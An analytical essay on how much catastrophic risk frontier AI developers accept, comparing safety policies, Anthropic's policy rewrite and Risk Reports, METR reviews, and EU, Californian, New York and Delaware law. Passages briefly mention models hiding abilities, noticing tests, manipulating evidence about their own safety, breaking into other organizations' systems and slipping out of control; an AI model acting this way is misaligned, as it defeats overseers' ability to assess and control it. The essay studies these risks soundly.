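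Line 2 borrows the figures in California's SB 53, which also appear in a draft federal bill from Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The familiar definition avoids arguments, but Line 2 applies the same probability to 51 deaths and to a million. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, extended with a slope of −1, comes to 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths. Line 2 is ten times as strict as this HSE-based limit near 50 deaths, but 2,000 times as lenient at a million. It needs at least one more limit for the largest disasters. It also omits a lasting loss of human control in which nobody has yet died.

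The clause is most likely to fail at its third line. A fifth of the experts' estimate of 8 in 10,000 a year is 1.6 in 10,000, which is eight times the limit, and the upper end of an honest range would be higher still. A company that adopted the clause today might have to stop work immediately, so managers would face great pressure to produce a lower estimate. An outside reviewer helps only if the company cannot choose and dismiss the reviewer at will.

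Line 4 sets a clear consequence, a pause, but doesn't cover models already in use. It should also require the company to restrict a released model if the estimate rises later, as the developer described by Clymer and colleagues would. A company cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them, so that kind of release would need a larger safety buffer from the start.

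Line 5 is stricter than Koessler and colleagues recommend. They would weigh a risk threshold alongside other considerations, including what competitors are likely to do. The board could move closer to their view by letting a crossed limit trigger an outside review instead of a stop. That would be easier to accept while estimates are poor, but the pressure to proceed despite crossing the limit would be greatest when a rival was about to release something better.

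The last line addresses the problem of developers replacing specific limits with vaguer ones. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety policies. One of xAI's policies set a numerical criterion for release, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, and a later version replaced it with general wording about acceptable risk. Ninety days' notice would give employees, investors and regulators time to object to such a change, but the clause doesn't give them a vote on it.

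## Do frontier safety policies say how much risk a company accepts?

The frontier safety policies that developers have published look quite different from that clause. Most rely on capability thresholds. A company names something a model might be able to do, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, and decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability needs. It then works through four steps:

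1. Staff test whether a new model has the ability, or comes so close that they cannot rule it out.
2. If it does, the company adds the safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions and better protection against theft.
3. Someone judges whether the safeguards are good enough.
4. The company releases the model or holds it back.

The company accepts some risk at the third step, usually without stating a figure. Similarly, a road authority might require stronger brakes on lorries over 40 tonnes because it knows that heavy lorries are more dangerous, but nobody can work out from that threshold how many deaths it is prepared to accept.

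Risk can grow without any model crossing a new capability threshold. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and each attempt that gets through has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With 1,000 attempts a year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1%. If the product becomes more popular and attempts rise to 10,000, the chance is about 1%. The model's capabilities haven't changed, so the company has no new threshold to respond to, but a 0.5% limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe would require it to act.

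### Three policies compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, was still current as of the December 2 update to Anthropic's policy page. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) have the same basic design.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
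| Trigger | Four thresholds for what models can do or how people use them | "High" or "Critical" capability in any category | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds |
| Standard for residual risk | A strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that the risk is down to an acceptable level |
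| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee | Internal councils |

The most obvious difference in coverage is cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves them out of its core threats, but acknowledges the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own. A model that was excellent at hacking but poor at biology could cross a threshold at OpenAI and Google DeepMind without crossing one at Anthropic.

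OpenAI's two levels also trigger safeguards at different times. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability could open new routes, so it needs them during development as well.

A risk appetite would belong in the third row, but "significantly", "sufficiently" and "acceptable" all fit a yearly risk of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's wording is also a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself for its first threshold, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapons, but it gives no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting.

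Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of 12 developers more systematically. They scored each policy against 65 criteria they drew up from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%.

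Stelling and colleagues found that defining a risk tolerance was among the policies' weakest points. Almost no company set a numerical one, and companies also failed to name capabilities that would make them pause development. The researchers work at SaferAI, which campaigns for numerical tolerances, so a developer might object that they marked the policies against their own ideal. That could explain some of the low overall scores, but not the absence of numerical tolerances.

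### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's early policies came closer to setting a limit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

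Anthropic never defined "acceptable" risk as a probability. Its first policy did require a sixfold margin, measured by the scale of training, between the models it tested and the next threshold. Anthropic removed that figure in October 2024 because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. By February 2026, it was struggling to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

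Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the general promise to pause. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading experts a team would need to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its existing filters, access controls and security to cover this danger, and to recommend ways for governments to detect such threats early. It recommends that the industry go further and make models secure even against well-funded teams, probably with protection strong enough to stop most hacking operations by leading state agencies.

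Anthropic justifies the split as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to the public depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Whether a pause by a careful company makes the world less safe depends on how dangerous its own models are. Suppose they carry a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe and two rivals' models carry 1% each, for a total of about 2.2%. A pause removes the 0.2%, so it makes the world less safe only if the rivals' combined risk rises from 2% to more than 2.2%. That is quite plausible, since the rivals might gain customers and feel less pressure to match a careful competitor. But if the company's own models also carry a 1% risk, a pause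 makes the world less safe only if the rivals' combined risk rises from 2% to more than 3%.

The old promise applied when Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. The collective-action argument is likely to be weakest in that situation, but it isn't always weak, because a company can miss its own strict standard and still be much safer than its rivals.

Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic answers that it always intended the policy to be "a living document". That is true, but it also means that nobody outside the company could safely have treated those promises as limits.

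Critics could add that the danger was hypothetical. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The clarification shows that the rewrite did not rule out pausing, but it does not restore the obligation to pause.

A deeper problem is that every developer can make the same argument, and if each waits for the others to commit first, none will. Anthropic responds with two conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until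 its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These promises are better than nothing, since a rival could trigger the second one by being careful. But neither promise applies to the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not.

### Risk levels in words

The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each must describe the dangers, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards and the residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This is more than most companies publish about any risk. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other developers' models are just as dangerous.

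Anthropic said the reports would "quantify risk" when it announced them, but it mostly grades risk in words. An earlier report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk "Very low but not negligible". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and rated the risk from automated research "low".

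Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its August misalignment rating on eight main claims. Two of them are that severe, unknown and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Unless each phrase has a stated range, readers have to choose their own. One reader might take the phrases to mean 2% and 60%, which leaves a 0.8% chance that such misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to prevent a catastrophe. Another might choose 0.1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.02% chance. The first figure is 40 times the second, and a board with a limit of 0.1% would need to know which one Anthropic meant.

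Anthropic also lists ways its argument could be wrong. Its models might hide their abilities better than it believes, notice more often that they are being tested, or change suddenly as they get larger. Ord and colleagues' formula would add a probability for these possibilities to the total. Readers can't tell from a one-word rating how much Anthropic allowed for them.

The reports do disclose facts that a rating would hide. The August report disclosed that contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models over eleven months while the filters for biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are presumably easier to identify than anonymous customers, so this was less dangerous than switching the filters off for everyone. Still, an estimate of residual risk can be no more reliable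 than the company's record of which safeguards were running.

A Risk Report covers Anthropic's own models up to a particular date, whereas Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" covers every developer's models, including future ones. A "low" rating and his estimate could therefore both be right. A company could also publish "low" ratings for years while the overall danger became very large.

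### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2026) agreed with the February report's conclusion that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests. It found the evidence in the report itself inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a small survey of its staff and counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR also noted that Anthropic did not account for a large acceleration of AI research before full automation.

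That kind of acceleration was the main issue in August. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", where Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). For this second route, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

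In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

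METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

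No measurement of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's broader assessment in November found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally true, but readers could easily have thought the threshold was still some way off. A safety buffer of 25% would have lowered the trigger to 1.5, and Anthropic would have had to act by August.

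A doubling in the pace of AI progress may also be a late warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to cause one. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total pace. Finding them takes both people's time and experiments that need computing power. On a simple economic model, researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast, and about ten times once the easiest discoveries are gone. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, concludes from that assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

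Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a separate review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It did not use that right or redact anything, but reviewers who need the company's permission to publish may still write more cautiously.

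### The November decision

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks, in successive versions of its prospectus. On October 26 it wrote that none of its current models had exceeded the threshold. On November 2 it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had done so, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

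The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, and judged, with some uncertainty, that it did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. Acting on expectations makes sense when the evidence arrives late, and Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened. But Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it means, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when.

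The decision brought the following plans into effect:

- ambitious research projects on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
- systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies, including tests of the testing methods
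- an internal team that finds more ways around the company's safeguards than everyone in its public reward programme combined
- Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one independent outside reviewer

Some of this was already under way. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached its goal for internal testing of safeguards on October 6, at least for biological weapons. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

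None of the plans requires Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at the same threshold are far more demanding. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that its models could not significantly help even a malicious insider with full access, up to the chief executive, cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer examine whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

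Twenty days after the decision, the company paused general releases of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is six weeks, and Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

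This supports Anthropic's claim that it can still pause without a rule that forces it to. However, the company is delaying releases, not stopping development, and "satisfied" is no more precise than "acceptable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is close to a risk appetite statement, but it includes no measurable tolerance.

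### When every developer adds almost nothing

A company that cannot show that its risk is low may argue instead that its marginal risk is low, because competitors have released similar models or soon will. OpenAI's framework also allows this argument. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it acknowledges this publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

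The trouble is that every developer can pass such a test while the total risk rises sharply. Suppose three developers each have a new model that could help someone start a pandemic. An attacker needs only one of them, so the second and third models add little:

| Models released | Yearly chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Any one | 0.95% |
| Any two | 0.98% |
| All three | 1.00% |

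Each of the three developers expects the other two to release, and calculates that its own model will raise the yearly risk from 0.98% to 1.00%, an increase of 0.02 percentage points. If the limit on marginal risk is 0.05 points, all three pass and release. The yearly risk then rises from 0.10% to 1.00%, an increase of 0.90 points. The increases the developers calculated add up to only 0.06 points, so the other 0.84 points do not appear in any developer's assessment.

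The first company to release adds 0.85 points, so it would fail the test if it had to compare its model with those already on the market. It passes only by counting models its rivals have not yet released. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in relation to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risks from the other two models may well be unavoidable for any one developer, but the three companies together, or a regulator, could avoid the risks from all three.

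Anthropic has two useful protections against this. If it relies partly on a marginal argument while the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. These rules make the total risk harder to ignore but do not cap it.

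Some thresholds also have a fixed baseline, which prevents part of the drift. When Anthropic judges whether a model can replace scarce weapons experts, its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. A model can therefore meet these thresholds even if last year's models were nearly as dangerous. But the baselines only determine whether a model needs safeguards. When the company later decides how much residual risk to accept, it can still cite its competitors to justify the decision.

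### Better than a heat map?

On the hypothetical heat map, a service outage scored 15 and a pandemic scored 5. That cannot happen under a frontier safety policy, because the company never ranks biological weapons against its outages. The company can also test for a dangerous ability before anyone gets hurt, without first estimating the likelihood of a pandemic. Crossing a threshold leads to specific safeguards, whereas a red cell on a heat map may lead only to a discussion.

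The policies still put very different levels of risk in the same band. A model that gives a science graduate modest but significant help with a known weapon crosses the same Anthropic threshold as one that provides a complete working plan. Anthropic can strengthen the safeguards for the second model, but its policy doesn't require stronger ones until a model reaches the next threshold.

Shared causes are a problem for these policies too. A thief who stole a model could strip out its protections against biological, chemical and cyber misuse at once, even though the company may have assessed each danger separately. Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will include an overall assessment, which a heat map lacks. But verbal ratings are as hard to add up as a heat map's colours, so nobody can calculate the combined risk when misalignment and automated research are each rated "low".

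Anthropic's August ratings are also like a heat map in that they have no stated limit. When the risk from misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low", the company published and explained the change. If the next report raised the rating to "moderate", Anthropic would have to explain why the benefits justified the risk, but its board could not determine from the policy whether "moderate" was too high.

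## What does the law require companies and their boards to decide?

No law in the European Union, California, New York or Delaware caps the probability of a catastrophe from a frontier model. A board that wonders whether a "moderate" risk is too high will therefore find no legal figure to check it against. These laws do require the company to make certain decisions itself:

| Law | What the company must decide | Who can challenge it |
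|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | What counts as acceptable risk, with reasons | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Its own thresholds, which it must publish and follow | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | State attorney general and financial regulator |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | How the board will learn of critical risks | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
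| Delaware's public benefit law | How to balance profit against other interests | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

### Acceptance criteria in Europe

The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms such models could do to health, safety, rights or society. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code that independent experts prepared. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety rules. A signatory must:

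1. Divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that its model has not reached.
2. State which safeguards each tier requires.
3. Estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its models so far.
4. Explain why using the tiers in this way keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

The main risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In biology, for example, a company's second tier might cover models that help a science graduate make a known pathogen, and its third tier might cover models that help design a new one. The company must also leave a safety margin for tests that miss an ability, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. With a sensible margin, the company would place a model that scored just below the third tier in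 that tier.

The company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or recall it. This rule is similar to the general promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026. Anthropic signed the code, so it still has such a rule for models it sells in Europe, but it decides for itself what counts as "acceptable".

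A company could follow every step in the code whether it tolerated a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and it would not have to state the figure. Signatories must estimate probability and severity, but they may do so in words. One of the code's examples is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", so a heat map would meet this requirement.

The code is stricter about giving reasons. The company must send its full safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and say what would undermine that explanation. Officials can therefore compare the risks different developers accept, although the public gets only summaries. The simplest way for a company to comply is to make a board committee responsible for overseeing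 these risks and an executive who does not run research or products responsible for monitoring them.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. Meta said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

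The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn or recalled, although it calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, a fifth of the yearly cost of the $3 billion safeguard in the earlier example. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is probably a greater threat than the fine.

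The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organizations' systems, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). An investigation might eventually show whether officials are willing to reject a developer's own idea of acceptable risk.

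### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Each company chooses its own thresholds and can base them entirely on what its models can do. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the law extends whistleblower protections (Goodwin, 2025).

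A company must follow the framework it has published. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million before they passed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but some summaries still give the old figure.

This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. If a developer published the sample clause's limit of 1 in 50,000 a year, the attorney general could ask to see the estimate behind each release. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" would be much harder to enforce. Still, a company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can see when it materially weakens its commitments.

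Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and the California Legislature exempted these summaries from public records requests. They cover some of the most important assessments, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released, and the public may know least about that model.

Legislators in California and New York had passed bills that came closer to setting a limit. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments that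 brought the act into line with California's law removed the ban. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than "acceptable", but under either ban a court would have had to decide whether a company had taken too much risk.

Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk explain that large developers must write, publish and follow their own frameworks. The revenue threshold is the same as California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are a tenth of the amounts in the original act.

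New York's Department of Financial Services also gets broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to asking companies for numerical risk limits, though they may not ask AI developers for them.

### A Delaware board's duty to know

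Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. The duty of oversight comes from the 1996 Caremark case, which involved a health care company that had paid roughly $250 million after employees broke rules on payments to doctors. The state's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Shareholders can sue directors who never set one up, or who had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. They sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company, not to the people it harmed.

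Such suits nearly always failed until Marchand v. Barnhill in 2019. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people, and shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

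Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors did not regularly discuss it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both companies argued that they dealt with safety regulators as the law required, but the courts did not accept that this could replace a system for informing the board. By that logic, an AI developer that publishes an SB 53 framework would still need such a system.

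A Delaware court would very likely treat catastrophic misuse as critical for a company that describes it at length in its prospectus. The board of such a company needs a committee responsible for the risk, regular reports on it, and a rule about which incidents managers must bring to directors at once. The duty also weakens the lawyers' case for keeping estimates of outsiders' losses off the register. Plaintiffs can use a written estimate, but they can also use minutes that show directors never discussed the subject.

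Courts are much less willing to judge what directors do with the information. After the 2008 financial crisis, shareholders sued Citigroup's directors for failing to see the danger in subprime mortgages. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims in 2009 because judges would have had to decide with hindsight whether the board had taken too much business risk. Directors are therefore safer from an oversight suit if they hear that a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, discuss it and lawfully approve the release than if they never ask about the risk.

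Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law, even when the fine is tiny compared with the profit. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to depart from its own framework, so directors who knowingly allowed that could face an oversight suit on top of the company's $1 million penalty. If the breach led to a disaster, the suit could cost far more than the penalty.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

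Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight each deserves. If directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, their decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. In the earlier example, a board could probably lawfully value a dollar of harm to outsiders at 50 cents and buy the $3 billion safeguard, or value it at 10 cents and decline.

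The people at risk cannot sue over that choice, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, whereas 2% of the company would have cost $30 billion. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%. A family that lost someone in an AI-enabled epidemic might sue for damages, but it could not challenge how the board had weighed the family's safety against profit.

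### A suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), which legislators had not done. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, 2026, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*).

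The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits challenge five practices:

- letting AI systems build better versions of themselves
- trying to create AGI or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
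- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that might slip out of their developers' control

They also call this conduct a public nuisance and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Some of these practices would be easier to challenge in court than others. Hacking is already a crime, and a court could examine particular incidents. A judge asked to ban models that could cause a catastrophe would have to decide how much risk is too much, since every frontier model might pose some. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the main harm has not happened. The executives' warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are little evidence of whether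 a given model exceeds any particular level of risk.

A narrower request is pending in Florida, whose attorney general sued OpenAI in June. In September the state asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it paused training of its most capable models after that filing, so a lawsuit can affect development before a judge rules.

Developers also face a suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. Whatever its merits, the suit shows the legal risk competitors take when they try to agree on a limit among themselves.

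### Who may set the limit?

Some people want a public body to set the limit because most of those who would die in an AI-enabled pandemic own no shares in the developer and have never agreed to the risk. In Britain, a public regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets the limits on how much danger a chemical plant may pose to its neighbours, and it would be strange to leave them to the plant's owner. A public body can also divide a total risk limit among all the companies that contribute to the risk and bind those that refuse to cooperate, which no single developer can do.

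Developers have a reasonable case for making the first judgement. They know their models best, and a number fixed in law might be obsolete or impossible to measure within a year. American nuclear regulators took seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt their safety goals, while developers replace their models every few months. Governments can also set bad limits. Swenson describes President Trump as a proponent of rapid AI development to stay ahead of China, and a lenient federal limit would let developers present almost any risk as officially approved. No single government represents everyone at risk, and even the EU, with about 450 million people, has only roughly 1 in 18 of the world's population.

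But developers' better knowledge of the risk is a reason to let them estimate it, not to let them decide how much of it strangers should bear. In aviation, the manufacturer works out how an aircraft might fail, but the regulator sets the limit for catastrophic failures at 1 in a billion per flight hour. This went wrong with the 737 MAX, because Boeing misclassified the failure and the standard was not applied to it. A public limit on AI risk would therefore need officials with the skill and access to check a developer's estimate.

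The EU's AI Office can inspect a developer's reasoning and require changes, but it has no public risk limit to compare the developer's conclusions with. Under its power to demand information, the Office could start by asking every signatory what yearly chance of catastrophe it considers acceptable.

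## What do the crises at OpenAI and Anthropic show about enforcing a limit?

Even if a developer gave officials a yearly figure, the figure would restrain the company only if someone there could stop a release without being overruled. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, but he was back within a week. OpenAI and Anthropic now have more elaborate governance arrangements, but no open conflict has tested them yet.

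### What OpenAI's directors could do in 2023

OpenAI's directors were, formally, unusually independent of investors. They sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details.

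Later accounts from two of the four directors show how little they could see for themselves. Helen Toner said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. Much of his evidence came from one other executive, and he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

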